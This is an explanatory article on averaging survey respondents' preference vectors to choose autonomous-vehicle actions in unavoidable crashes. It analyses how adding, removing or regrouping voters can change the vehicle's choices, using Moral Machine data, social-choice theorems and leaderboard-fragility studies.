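# Stability of Averaged Voter Preferences for Autonomous Vehicles

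## How does an average of people's preferences choose for a vehicle?

Preference averaging is a proposed way to program how an autonomous vehicle chooses what to do in an unavoidable accident. Developers ask many people which of two bad outcomes they would rather see, fit a list of numerical weights to each person's answers, and take the mean of all the lists. In an emergency, the vehicle's software scores each available option with the mean weights and carries out the highest-scoring one. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the MIT Media Lab proposed the method in 2017. It belongs to computational social choice, the field that studies algorithms for combining many people's preferences into one decision. Different participants or different answers can change the average and therefore the vehicle's choices.

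The founding paper, by Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, opens with a car whose brakes have failed. If the car stays on course it hits a wall and its three passengers die, one of them a young girl. If it swerves it kills a male athlete and his dog, who are crossing the street on a red light. Ethicists have no agreed set of principles from which to derive the answer. Noothigattu and colleagues propose to aggregate people's opinions instead, in four steps:

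1. Voters compare pairs of options, ideally a few dozen pairs each. A feature vector describes every option: how many people it would kill, their ages, whether they are passengers, and so on.
2. An algorithm learns a preference vector for each voter, with one weight per feature.
3. The developers average all the preference vectors into one.
4. When a dilemma arises, the software multiplies each option's features by the average weights, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total.

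### Where the answers came from

The data came from the Moral Machine, a website launched in June 2016 and described in *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018). Visitors saw drawings of two possible outcomes of an unavoidable accident, each fatal to a different group of one to five characters, and clicked on the one they thought the car should bring about. Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was fully random, and the site drew the other twelve from about 26 million possibilities, two for each of six contrasts: gender, age, fitness, social status, species and number of lives. The site also randomised which group would survive if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The dilemmas presented every death and every character's age and occupation as certain, which Awad and colleagues call technologically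 unrealistic.

By 2018 the site had gathered 39.61 million decisions. Noothigattu and colleagues used a smaller set of 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 voters, about 14 each. Of their 23 features, 20 count the victims of each character type (such as man, pregnant woman, female doctor or dog), one totals those counts, one records whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and one records whether they are crossing legally. Fourteen answers are few for estimating 23 weights, and Noothigattu and colleagues concede that each voter's estimated vector of weights may not be truly accurate.

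The voters also selected themselves by visiting the site, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers against treating the results as the final word on what society prefers. Researchers still use the data. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), for example, fits one vector of 24 weights to each country's answers and treats the country as a single voter.

### From answers to weights

People do not answer with perfect consistency, so the learning step needs a model of their errors. Noothigattu and colleagues use the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which originated in L. L. Thurstone's 1927 work on comparative judgment. If x is an option's feature vector and β is a voter's preference vector, the voter's typical utility for that option is the weighted sum β·x. Each time the voter compares two options, the utility of each is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean β·x and variance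 1/2, and the voter picks the option with the higher utility.

The difference between two independent normal quantities is itself normal. Here its mean is β·(x−z) and its variance is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. The chance that the voter chooses x over z is therefore

P(x over z) = Φ(β·(x−z)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Two options with equal scores give Φ(0), or 50%. A lead of one unit gives 84%, and a lead of two gives 98%.

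The algorithm chooses the weights β that make the voter's actual choices most probable. It does this by maximising the sum of log Φ(β·(x−z)) over all of the voter's comparisons, where x is the option the voter chose and z is the one they rejected. The sum is concave in β, so any peak the algorithm reaches is the highest one, and the search is fast enough to repeat for 1.3 million people.

Since the variance is the same for everybody, a person's preference vector is long if their answers follow a clear pattern and short if their answers look nearly random.

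### Why the mean?

A car with failed brakes has only a split second to respond, which is too little time to evaluate 1.3 million individual models. Noothigattu and colleagues therefore average the models offline and give the vehicle a single vector.

Ideally that vector would reproduce the population's preference profile, meaning the shares of voters who hold each possible ranking of the options. Noothigattu and colleagues saw no straightforward way to compute the best vector for that purpose, so they matched utilities instead. Their proof is short. Take any option x and average the utilities of all N voters. Voter i's utility is normal with mean βᵢ·x and variance 1/2, so the average is normal with mean β̄·x and variance 1/(2N), where β̄ is the mean of the preference vectors. Now let a single vector β stand in for the whole population. It produces a utility with mean β·x and variance 1/2.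 The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how poorly one probability distribution substitutes for another, and in this case it comes to

constant + (β̄·x − β·x)²,

where the constant does not depend on β. The square is never negative, and it is zero at β = β̄. This holds for every x at once, so the same vector is the best substitute even in dilemmas that no voter ever saw.

The proof shows that the mean is the best match for average utility, which was only a proxy for the preference profile, so Noothigattu and colleagues tested the proxy by experiment. They drew voters at random, drew a ranking from each voter's model, and applied the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for each option ranked below it. Across 3,000 test dilemmas, the Borda winner matched the average vector's choice 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten.

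The agreement is close, but MIT Media Lab's *A voting-based system for ethical decision making*, the project's web page, overstates it. The page describes the system's decision as likely to be the same as if someone had asked each of the 1.3 million voters. The experiment compared the average only with models of the voters, and Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know which option the real voters' combined preferences would select.

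Welfare economics supplies another argument for the mean. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of features. The population's average utility is then a sum of the same features, weighted by the average weights. Choosing by the average weights therefore means choosing the option with the highest total utility. They also invoke the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 proof that a social preference must be a weighted sum of individual utilities if it obeys the axioms of expected utility theory and is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is.

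The theorem does not determine how much each person should count, and this is the argument's weakest point for vehicles. The Thurstone–Mosteller model measures each person's utility in units of the size of that person's own random error. People who answer consistently therefore have more influence than people who waver, and it is hard to see a moral reason for that.

Giving every vector the same length removes the problem. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) do this in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* and prove that one comparison per voter is then enough to estimate a large population's mean vector, if the researchers can choose the comparisons freely. It is not enough to estimate how widely the voters differ around that mean. The general framework is now called linear social choice, and *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) applies it to models trained on human feedback.

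### A worked example

Suppose that only two features count, the number of passengers killed and the number of pedestrians killed. Staying on course kills three passengers, so its feature vector is (3, 0). Swerving kills two pedestrians, which gives (0, 2). Three invented voters have these weights:

| | Weight per passenger killed | Weight per pedestrian killed | Score for staying | Score for swerving | Higher score |
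|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −0.4 | −0.4 | −1.2 | −0.8 | Swerving |
| Ben | −0.5 | −0.6 | −1.5 | −1.2 | Swerving |
| Carla | −0.3 | −1.4 | −0.9 | −2.8 | Staying |
| Average | −0.4 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −1.6 | Staying |

The vehicle stays on course and the three passengers die, although two of the three voters prefer swerving. Ana favours swerving by 0.4 and Ben by 0.3, while Carla favours staying by 1.9. The margin under the average vector is the mean of the voters' margins, (1.9 − 0.4 − 0.3)/3 = 0.4 in favour of staying.

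Noothigattu and colleagues prove a theorem that links the average to voting. The option with the highest average score wins, or ties for first, under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never penalises an option for rising in someone's ranking. But the votes in the theorem come from the average vector's own model, so the electorate is in effect many noisy copies of one average person, not people with different preferences like Ana, Ben and Carla.

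Doubling the average vector to (−0.8, −1.6) changes the scores to −2.4 and −3.2, and the vehicle still stays on course. Multiplying the vector by any positive number changes the size of the margin β̄·(x−z) but not its sign, so only a change in the vector's direction can reverse a choice. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) build their analysis on this point in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*

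The lengths of individual vectors help set the direction of the average. If Carla's weights shrink to a third of their size, she still ranks every pair of options the same way, but the average becomes about (−0.33, −0.49) and the vehicle swerves.

### A last resort and a proof of concept

Noothigattu and colleagues meant the average to apply only when every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law does not settle what to do. They call their implementation a proof of concept. Ariel Procaccia, a co-author, told The Outline for its article *What would the average human do?*, "We are not saying that the system is ready for deployment."

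Germany's 2017 guidelines for automated driving prohibit distinctions based on personal features such as age, and The Outline noted that they would preclude a system like this one. Procaccia told the magazine that the system would kill a homeless person to spare someone who is not homeless if forced to choose. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that using features such as gender and profession is contentious. A version for German roads would have to leave such features out.

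Critics have also objected that these dilemmas are extremely rare. Awad and colleagues reply that people need to agree beforehand on how to resolve them, however rare they are.

### Four meanings of "stability"

When researchers discuss this method's stability, they may mean any of four properties, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The simplest kind of stability is resistance to changes in who votes. If Ben drops out of the example, the average becomes (−0.35, −0.9) and the vehicle still stays on course. If Carla drops out instead, the average becomes (−0.45, −0.5) and the vehicle swerves.

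Errors in the vectors can make the average wrong even when the electorate stays the same. The algorithm may misjudge a voter's weights from 14 answers, or the voter may answer the same question differently a week later. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) covers repeated answers of this kind, using the term "response stability".

Noothigattu and colleagues use "stable" to mean that a system chooses consistently across option sets. Suppose the software chooses to stay when it could also swerve left or right. If a parked lorry then blocks the right-hand side, the software should still choose to stay. They prove that their system behaves this way. A fixed average vector does so easily because removing one option doesn't change the scores of the others. A new survey could replace the vector with one that reverses the ranking of every pair of options, and the system would still be stable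 in this sense.

Feffer and colleagues study stability by asking whether a strategic equilibrium exists, meaning a set of reported vectors from which no group could gain by changing only its own report. In their model of a majority and a minority, sometimes there is no equilibrium, and then at least one group could gain by changing its report, whatever the groups have reported.

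## How far can one person move the average, and when does the choice change?

In the three-voter example, the vehicle changed its choice when Carla dropped out but not when Ben did. A short calculation explains both results and works equally well for a million voters.

### Adding, removing or replacing a voter

Suppose N voters have preference vectors β₁, β₂ and so on, with mean β̄. The vectors then add up to Nβ̄. If someone with vector v joins, the sum becomes Nβ̄ + v and the number of voters becomes N + 1, so the average changes by

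(Nβ̄ + v)/(N + 1) − β̄ = (v − β̄)/(N + 1).

When a newcomer joins N voters, the average moves 1/(N + 1) of the way towards the newcomer's vector. It doesn't move if the newcomer's vector equals the average.

If voter i leaves, the average moves away from that person's vector:

(Nβ̄ − βᵢ)/(N − 1) − β̄ = (β̄ − βᵢ)/(N − 1).

For Carla this is ½[(−0.4, −0.8) − (−0.3, −1.4)] = (−0.05, 0.3), which moves the average from (−0.4, −0.8) to (−0.45, −0.5). If a new person replaces voter i, or voter i's preferences change, N stays the same and the average changes by (v − βᵢ)/N.

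Dividing by N keeps one person's effect small only if nobody's vector is very long, and the fitting step can produce very long vectors when a voter's few answers never conflict. In *Privacy-preserving Crowd-guided AI Decision-making in Ethical Dilemmas*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019) therefore add a norm bound, a cap B on the length of every individual vector. Two capped vectors are at most 2B apart, which happens when both have length B and point in opposite directions, so replacing one voter can move the average by at most 2B/N. The limit is also 2B/N when a voter leaves, and it is 2B/(N + 1) when one joins. Wang and colleagues measure length by adding up the absolute values of the weights, but the argument is the same for Euclidean length.

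They also prove that changing a single answer can, in the worst case, have as much effect as changing all of a person's answers. In their proof, a voter has compared one pair of very different options and otherwise only pairs of nearly identical ones. The one informative answer then determines the whole vector, and flipping that answer reverses it. The case is contrived, since the outcomes in every Moral Machine dilemma are visibly different. But it means that the cap alone does not limit what one answer can do, so that limit has to come from the choice of questions.

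### The condition for a reversal

Let x be the option the vehicle picks, y a rival, and z = x − y the difference between their feature vectors. The margin m = β̄·z is then positive. Each voter also has a personal margin βᵢ·z, which is positive if that voter prefers x. Since m is the mean of the personal margins, Nm is their sum, the electorate's total lead for x.

When v joins, the margin becomes (Nm + v·z)/(N + 1), which is negative only if v·z is below −Nm. The choice therefore reverses only if the newcomer's preference for y exceeds the existing voters' combined net preference for x. When voter i leaves, the margin becomes (Nm − βᵢ·z)/(N − 1), and the choice reverses only if βᵢ·z is above Nm. When one voter replaces another, the choice reverses only if the outgoing voter's margin minus the incoming voter's exceeds Nm.

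In the example, the total lead for staying on course is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. Carla's margin is 1.9, so removing her would change the choice to swerving. Ana and Ben prefer swerving, so removing either of them would widen the lead. To change the choice, a fourth voter would have to favour swerving by more than 1.2, over three times as strongly as Ana does.

Several departures together reverse the choice when the leavers' margins add up to more than Nm. Sorting the voters by margin, βᵢ·z, from highest to lowest and removing them from the top until their total exceeds Nm gives the smallest set of people whose absence would change the decision. At each step, the removed voters have the largest total of any group that size, so no smaller group could reverse the choice. If the vehicle has more than two options, the same procedure runs once for each rival to the winning option, and the smallest result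 is the number of departures needed to change the choice.

With 1,000 voters whose vectors have length at most 1, and two options whose feature difference z also has length at most 1, every personal margin lies between −1 and 1. If the average margin m is 0.02, the total lead is 20. Each departure or arrival can reduce that lead by at most 1, so a reversal takes at least 21 of them, since 20 could only produce a tie. A replacement can swap a margin of 1 for a margin of −1, which reduces the lead by 2, so 11 replacements may be enough.

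These are minimums, and they assume the people who leave have full-length vectors pointing exactly along z. If the strongest supporters of x have margins of only 0.3, 67 of them must leave.

With a fixed margin, the number of people needed to change the choice grows in proportion to the electorate. Under the same limits, overturning a margin of 0.02 in an electorate as large as the Moral Machine's 1,303,778 voters would take at least 26,076 departures or 13,038 replacements. These are still about 2% and 1% of the electorate, so a bigger survey protects a decision from a few individuals but not from a given percentage of the voters. A single person can matter only when the vote is nearly tied. With 1,000 voters, one departure can reverse a choice only if the margin m is below 0.001.

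### Can a vote backfire?

Suppose x wins before a new voter arrives and y wins afterwards. The old voters' total lead for x over y was positive, so the newcomer's margin for x over y must be negative, meaning the newcomer prefers y. An added voter can therefore change the winner only to an option that this voter likes better, regardless of how many options there are. Social choice theorists call this property participation, because it means nobody gets a worse result by voting than by staying at home.

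Participation is worth proving because many voting rules lack it. This failure is called the no-show paradox. Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams first described it in 1983 for the single transferable vote, which eliminates the weakest candidates one by one and passes on their votes. Moulin (1988), in *Condorcet's principle implies the no show paradox*, proved that it also affects every Condorcet-consistent rule once there are at least four options and 25 voters. A rule is Condorcet-consistent if it always elects the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote, when one exists.

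The true threshold is lower. In *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016) wrote the two requirements as logical formulas and used a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true at once, to obtain a proof that needs only 12 voters. For four options and up to 11 voters, the solver constructed a rule that meets both requirements, so 12 is the exact limit.

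In one of their smaller proofs, Brandt and colleagues show how a vote can backfire under the maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst head-to-head result is the least bad. They construct an electorate of six people in which four options, a, b, c and d, are tied, and a seventh person can get a worse result by voting however the rule breaks the tie. If it picks a or b, a newcomer who ranks the options a, b, c, d makes c the only winner, and so gets their third choice instead of their first or second. If it picks c or d, the same happens to a newcomer with the opposite ranking, whose vote makes b the winner.

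Moulin's theorem does not apply to the average vector because the average vector is not Condorcet-consistent. In the three-voter example, swerving is the Condorcet winner by two votes to one, but the vehicle stays on course. Adding up scores can override a majority, but it also guarantees participation, since each new voter adds a fixed amount to every option's total and changes nothing else. Scoring rules such as the Borda count satisfy participation for the same reason. They also satisfy reinforcement, which requires that if two separate electorates choose the same option, the combined electorate chooses it too. The average vector also satisfies reinforcement, because the combined margin is a weighted average of two positive margins.

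The guarantee applies to the vector that the algorithm has learned for a voter, which may not match the voter's real preferences. Because each person gives so few answers, the algorithm can easily get the order of two options wrong for a particular voter. Adding that voter may then push the vehicle away from the option they really prefer.

Participation is also a property of whole voters, and single answers behave differently. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (2025) gives an example in which option a has features (1, 0) and option b has features (2, 0). An answer that favours a over b lowers the first feature's weight, because b has more of that feature. But a has some of it too, so a's score also falls, even though the answer favoured a. Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, observed the same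 effect in models trained on people's preferences between two responses, which sometimes became less likely to produce the preferred response. They prove that such methods still satisfy a weaker condition called local pairwise monotonicity. In the example above, at least, b's score falls twice as far as a's, so a does gain on b.

*Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* presents the example as a reason to doubt whether such algorithms deserve trust. The example looks less alarming for vehicles. If the first feature is the number of passengers killed, someone who prefers one passenger death to two has shown that they consider passenger deaths bad. This should count against the one-death option when the alternative is to kill no passengers.

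### How many choices does a small movement change?

Nobody knows in advance which pair of options a vehicle will face, so it helps to estimate the share of all pairs for which a given shift in the average reverses the choice. Only the direction of the average affects choices, so this estimate requires converting the shift into an angle.

A shift of size δ can rotate the average β̄ by at most arcsin(δ/‖β̄‖), where ‖β̄‖ is the length of β̄. If β̄ is drawn as an arrow, the shift leaves its tip within a sphere of radius δ around the old tip. The angle between the old and new arrows is largest when the new arrow just touches the sphere. The two arrows and the shift then form a right-angled triangle with the old arrow as its longest side, so the sine of the angle is δ/‖β̄‖.

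Feffer and colleagues show how the angle between two preference vectors determines how often they lead to different choices. They assume that the options' features follow a spherically symmetric distribution, so the difference z = x − y between options x and y is equally likely to point in any direction. A preference vector ranks x above y when z points within 90° of it. Two vectors an angle θ apart rank a pair differently when z points within 90° of one vector but not the other. These directions form two wedges, each with an angle θ out of the full circle of 2π, so the chance of disagreement is 2θ/2π = θ/π. Feffer and colleagues use this result to measure how often the average agrees with each of two groups, but it can also compare an average with an earlier version of itself.

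With 1,000 voters and a norm bound of 1, replacing one person moves the average by at most δ = 0.002. The effect on choices depends heavily on how long the average is:

| Length of the average | Largest rotation | Share of pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.23° | 0.13% |
| 0.1 | 1.1° | 0.64% |
| 0.01 | 11.5° | 6.4% |

One person can change about one choice in 800 in the top row and about one in 16 in the bottom row. The average vector becomes as short as the one in the bottom row when large groups hold opposing vectors that mostly cancel out. If its length fell below 0.002, replacing one person's vector could make it point in any direction.

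The table shows the worst case, a rotation that occurs only if the outgoing and incoming voters have exactly opposite vectors of the maximum length, almost at right angles to the average. Most replacements would rotate the average much less.

The symmetric distribution is a more serious problem, because real dilemmas do not resemble it. The supplement by Awad and colleagues describes how the Moral Machine builds its questions. For a gender dilemma, the site draws one to five female characters and puts the male counterpart of each on the other side, such as a male doctor for a female doctor. For an age dilemma, it matches each younger character with an older one of the same gender. For a dilemma about the number of lives, it puts identical groups on both sides and adds one to four extra characters to one of them. The differences between options therefore point in a limited set of directions,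 and each type of dilemma tests only a few of the weights.

This can make the θ/π formula badly wrong. Suppose the average weights are −0.50 for each man killed and −0.51 for each woman, again with 1,000 voters whose vectors have length at most 1. A vehicle that must hit either one man or one woman hits the man, with a margin of 0.01 and a total lead of 10. For this pair, z is (1, −1), which has length 1.41, so replacing one voter can reduce the lead by up to 2.83. Four replacements can therefore reverse the choice here and in every other dilemma that sets women against an equal number of men. Yet four replacements shift the average by at most 0.008, and under the formula this shift would reverse about 0.36% of pairs.

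In other dilemmas, the choice is much harder to reverse than the formula suggests. If the vehicle must hit either one man or two, the margin is 0.5 and the total lead is 500, so reversing the choice takes at least 251 replacements.

The share of choices reversed therefore depends on how often each type of dilemma occurs. Not counting variations such as traffic signals, the site's six types include 461 distinct dilemmas about age, 791 about gender and 1,168,629 about the number of lives. Dilemmas about the number of lives make up 82% of the distinct dilemmas, but the site shows visitors all six types equally often. The mixture in real emergencies would be different again, and a developer would need to know it at least roughly before promising that a new survey will change only a small share of a vehicle's choices.

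### Removing real votes

Worst-case calculations don't show how fragile a real set of preferences is. Some evidence comes from rankings of language models. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people submit a question, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which is closely related to the Thurstone–Mosteller model. Each language model i has a score θᵢ, and the chance that i beats j is σ(θᵢ − θⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve much like Φ.

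In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that deleting as few as two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes changes the top-ranked model from GPT-4-0125-preview to GPT-4-1106-preview. In those two votes, GPT-4-1106-preview lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Deleting three votes changes which models are in the top five.

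They ran the same check on other collections of comparisons, including sports results:

| Dataset | Comparisons deleted to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| ATP tennis matches | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
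| MT-bench | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

MT-bench, the most stable of the rankings, uses 80 questions that its designers wrote to separate strong models from weak ones, and experts judged the answers. The other language-model rankings use questions submitted by the public. Huang and colleagues suggest that this explains the difference in stability, though they did not test the explanation. They also found that a ranking is more fragile when the scores are closer, as one would expect from the condition βᵢ·z > Nm. The top two models on Chatbot Arena had nearly equal scores, so their order was especially easy to reverse. Reversing most other pairs on the site would take far more deletions.

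#### Why a joint fit needs an approximation

One can find the smallest set of voters whose removal changes an averaged choice by sorting voters by their contributions to the total lead. Each voter contributes βᵢ·z regardless of who else is present, so the effects of removing several voters add up. Bradley–Terry scores, by contrast, come from fitting all the votes together. Losing to a weak model lowers a model's score more than losing to a strong one, and which models count as weak depends on the other votes. Deleting one vote changes every score a little and therefore changes how much the remaining votes matter.

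An exhaustive search is out of the question. There are about 1.65 billion ways to delete just two of Chatbot Arena's votes, and each would require a new fit. Huang and colleagues use a shortcut called the Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation, which a team led by Tamara Broderick introduced in 2020. It works as follows:

1. Fit the scores to all the votes and pick two models that are close together, one at or above the cut-off (first place, say) and one below it.
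2. Give each vote a weight of 1 and calculate how fast the gap between the two models would change if that weight began to fall. This slope serves as an estimate of what deleting the vote would do.
3. Delete the votes with the most damaging estimates, up to a set share of the data.
4. Fit the scores again without those votes and check whether the order has really changed. If it has not, move on to the next pair.

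Because of the last step, every reported reversal is real. But the search can miss some, so the true minimum may be smaller than the numbers in the table. On a dataset of about 50,000 votes, the whole procedure takes under three minutes on a personal computer.

If researchers deleted a single answer instead of a whole voter, preference averaging would require them to refit only the vector of the person who gave that answer.

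#### Chosen removals and random ones

Removing carefully chosen voters shifts the average far more than removing voters at random, because every deletion moves it in the same direction. A random removal includes supporters of both x and y, and the effects of removing them largely cancel.

Suppose 510 of 1,000 voters prefer x by a margin of exactly 1, and the other 490 prefer y by the same margin. The average margin is again 0.02. Someone who can choose which voters to remove must remove 21 supporters of x to reverse the choice. If 21 voters drop out at random, the choice reverses only if all of them support x, which has a chance of about one in 1.7 million. Even if half the voters drop out at random, the choice reverses only about a quarter of the time.

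The leaderboards show the same contrast. Some publish confidence intervals from the bootstrap, a method that redraws the votes at random many times and records how much the scores vary. Huang and colleagues found cases where the intervals indicated a single clear leader, but deleting a small, chosen set of votes ended its sole lead. The intervals describe what would probably happen with another crowd of similar voters, while the chosen deletions show how few people a result depends on. That number matters more if someone might be able to influence who takes part.

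Grishina, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies*, tested random omission directly, though not with people's moral preferences. They scored 14 recommendation algorithms on 89 datasets, deleted scores at random, and ranked the algorithms again. They judged each ranking by how often its order agreed with the actual results for every set of three algorithms on every dataset. As they deleted more scores, Bradley–Terry rankings stayed almost as good, while rankings by the mean or sum of the scores quickly got worse.

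This problem with averages does not carry over to preference vectors. In the experiment, scores on different datasets are not comparable, and a randomly missing score affects only one algorithm. If that score is for an easy dataset, the algorithm's mean falls even though its performance hasn't changed. Bradley–Terry avoids this by comparing algorithms only on datasets where both have a score. When a voter leaves a preference average, every option loses that voter's score, so no option gains an accidental advantage. The experiment would better match a survey in which people skipped some of the questions.

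#### The Moral Machine

No research since the founding paper appears to include a removal test on the averaged Moral Machine vector. The closest thing is a set of checks on the site's published findings about how strongly people as a whole favour, for example, the young over the old. Rahwan (2018), in *Reporting Summary*, states that the main analysis left out 33,838 responses that took more than 30 minutes, and that a different time limit would have made no important difference. Leaving out unfinished sessions, or every answer a person gave after their first session, did not matter either.

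These checks are reassuring about the broad findings but provide little evidence about close decisions, because the researchers chose the exclusions based on data quality and did not look for the answers on which a particular choice depends. A general preference for sparing the young can remain after many respondents are removed, while the choice changes in individual dilemmas with small margins.

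Wang and colleagues examine the average more directly, although they add noise to it and remove nobody. Their aim is differential privacy, a guarantee that changing one person's data alters the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε. To achieve it, they add a random number, typically of size 2B/(Nε), to every weight in the average. At ε = 1, each of the 23 weights moves, on average, by as much as one voter could move all the weights combined, so the total disturbance is about 23 times the most that any one voter could cause. In a sample of 200 Moral Machine voters, the noisy average kept more than 90% of the original's accuracy at predicting choices when ε was above 1, and more than 80% when ε was above 0.3.

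Even in a small electorate, most choices stay the same after a random shift much larger than any one voter could cause. But random noise rarely points in the direction that would reverse a particular close decision, so this experiment has the same limits as removing voters at random. A direct test would be simple, because the Moral Machine team has published the individual answers under anonymous identifiers. A researcher could fit the vectors, sort the voters by βᵢ·z for each dilemma in a sample, and count how many would have to be removed before the choice changed.

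## What happens when groups join, leave or change in size?

Electorates often gain or lose whole groups at once. The Moral Machine, for example, opened in English only, and Awad and colleagues added nine more languages between November 2016 and March 2017, partly to reach people who don't speak English. As with a single voter, if n newcomers with mean vector γ join N voters with mean β̄, the average moves n/(N + n) of the way from β̄ to γ, so a group as large as the existing electorate moves it halfway.

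### When the groups agree

Some choices are safe however large the groups are. By the reinforcement property, if two populations each pick x from the same options, they also pick it when they merge. With N₁ and N₂ voters and margins of m₁ and m₂ for x over any rival, their combined margin is

(N₁m₁ + N₂m₂)/(N₁ + N₂),

which is positive whenever m₁ and m₂ are.

H. Peyton Young called this property consistency in a 1975 paper. It concerns merging groups of voters, not removing options. Young showed that, among voting rules that work from rankings and treat all voters equally and all options equally, essentially only the scoring rules, such as the Borda count, are consistent.

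The proof works for any number of groups with any positive weights. If every country's average would make the vehicle swerve, the combined average would too, whatever the countries' relative weights.

Departures are less safe, since losing a group that prefers x can change the choice, as losing Carla did in the three-voter example.

Groups that choose differently have no such guarantee, and together they may pick an option that is neither group's first choice. Suppose the vehicle can kill three pedestrians, three passengers, or one of each. One group cares only about passengers, with weights of −1 per passenger and 0 per pedestrian, so it chooses to kill the three pedestrians. The other group has the opposite weights and chooses to kill the three passengers. If the groups are equally large, the average weights are (−0.5, −0.5) and the three options score −1.5, −1.5 and −1. The vehicle therefore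 kills one of each, which is both groups' second choice.

### Pooled answers

Consistency depends on fitting each voter's vector separately. Some systems instead fit one model to everyone's pooled answers, which requires fewer answers per person. One research team did this with online workers' judgments about which kidney patients should receive a transplant first.

Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020), in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that pooled fits violate consistency, which they call separability. The proof covers the Thurstone–Mosteller model, the Bradley–Terry model and many similar ones. Their example has three options, each with its own score, and two sets of answers:

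| | a against c | c against b | b against a | Fitted scores of a, b and c | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dataset | 6–4 | 100–1 | none | 0, −2.58, −0.25 | a, c, b |
| Second dataset | 6–4 | none | 100–1 | 0, 2.33, −0.25 | b, a, c |
| Both together | 12–8 | 100–1 | 100–1 | 0, 0.99, 1.97 | c, b, a |

In each dataset, *a* ranks above *c*, but in the merged data *c* ranks above *a*. In the separate datasets, the model can match *a*'s narrow lead over *c* exactly, because no other answers link the two. In the merged data, *c* beats *b* and *b* beats *a*, both overwhelmingly. The best fit therefore gives *a* about a 2% chance of beating *c*, even though *a* won 60% of their direct comparisons.

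Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia consider this behaviour sensible, since the merged data contain a strong consensus that neither dataset contained alone. It was also uncommon in the random datasets they generated. With three options, the Thurstone–Mosteller model violated consistency in about 1.5% of pairs of datasets, although the share rises with more options. If every voter's own scores put a above b, then with enough answers the pooled model very probably does so too.

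Preference averaging has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because each voter's vector is fitted to all of that voter's answers together. Suppose someone answers 13 questions today and 13 tomorrow. The vector fitted to each session may favour x over y, while the vector fitted to all 26 answers favours y. Averaging the vectors of different voters or countries is consistent, but fitting one new vector to two countries' combined answers can cause the same reversal.

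### Two opposed groups

When groups disagree, the result depends on their sizes and on how far apart their preferences are. Feffer and colleagues analyse a population made up of a majority and a minority, whose share is α. Everyone in a group has the same preference vector, every vector has length 1, and for now everyone reports truthfully. Feffer and colleagues consider only disputed pairs, which are options that the two groups rank in opposite orders, and calculate how often the average agrees with the minority.

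"Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?" finds that when two groups' preference vectors are averaged, a minority making up a share α of the voters wins less than that share of the disputed pairs. The shortfall grows with the angle φ between the two vectors.

To derive the exact share, draw the majority's vector as (1, 0) and the minority's as (cos φ, sin φ). This works for any number of features, because two vectors always lie in a common plane. The average is

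(1 − α + α cos φ, α sin φ),

and its angle θ from the majority's vector satisfies

tan θ = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ).

If the difference between two options is equally likely to point in any direction, the two groups prefer different options in φ/π of all pairs, and the average preference differs from the majority's in θ/π of all pairs. By consistency, when both groups prefer the same option, so does the average, so the average can differ from the majority only where the groups disagree. It therefore matches the minority's preference in θ/φ of the pairs on which they disagree.

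Take a minority of 30% whose vector is at right angles to the majority's. Then tan θ = 0.3/0.7, so θ is 23.2° and the minority wins 23.2/90, or about 26%. If the vectors are 170° apart, tan θ = 0.052/0.405, θ is only 7.3°, and the minority wins about 4%. The same formula gives the other results below:

| Group's share of the population | Disputed pairs won at 45° | At 90° | At 170° |
|---|---|---|---|
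| 30% | 29% | 26% | 4% |
| 45% | 45% | 44% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 55% | 56% | 79% |

The size of the margins explains the pattern. A 30% minority wins a pair only if its members' margin is more than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times the majority's. Many pairs matter a lot to one group and little to the other when the vectors are at right angles, but when they are almost opposite, nearly every pair matters about equally to both groups, so the larger group wins.

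Feffer and colleagues regard the shortfall as unfair to minorities, though that depends on the alternative. If people voted on each pair separately, a 30% minority in this model would never win a disputed pair, so it does better under averaging than under majority rule. The pairs it wins are also those where it has much more at stake than the majority. But averaging protects the minority least when the two groups are most opposed, which is when the minority has the most to lose.

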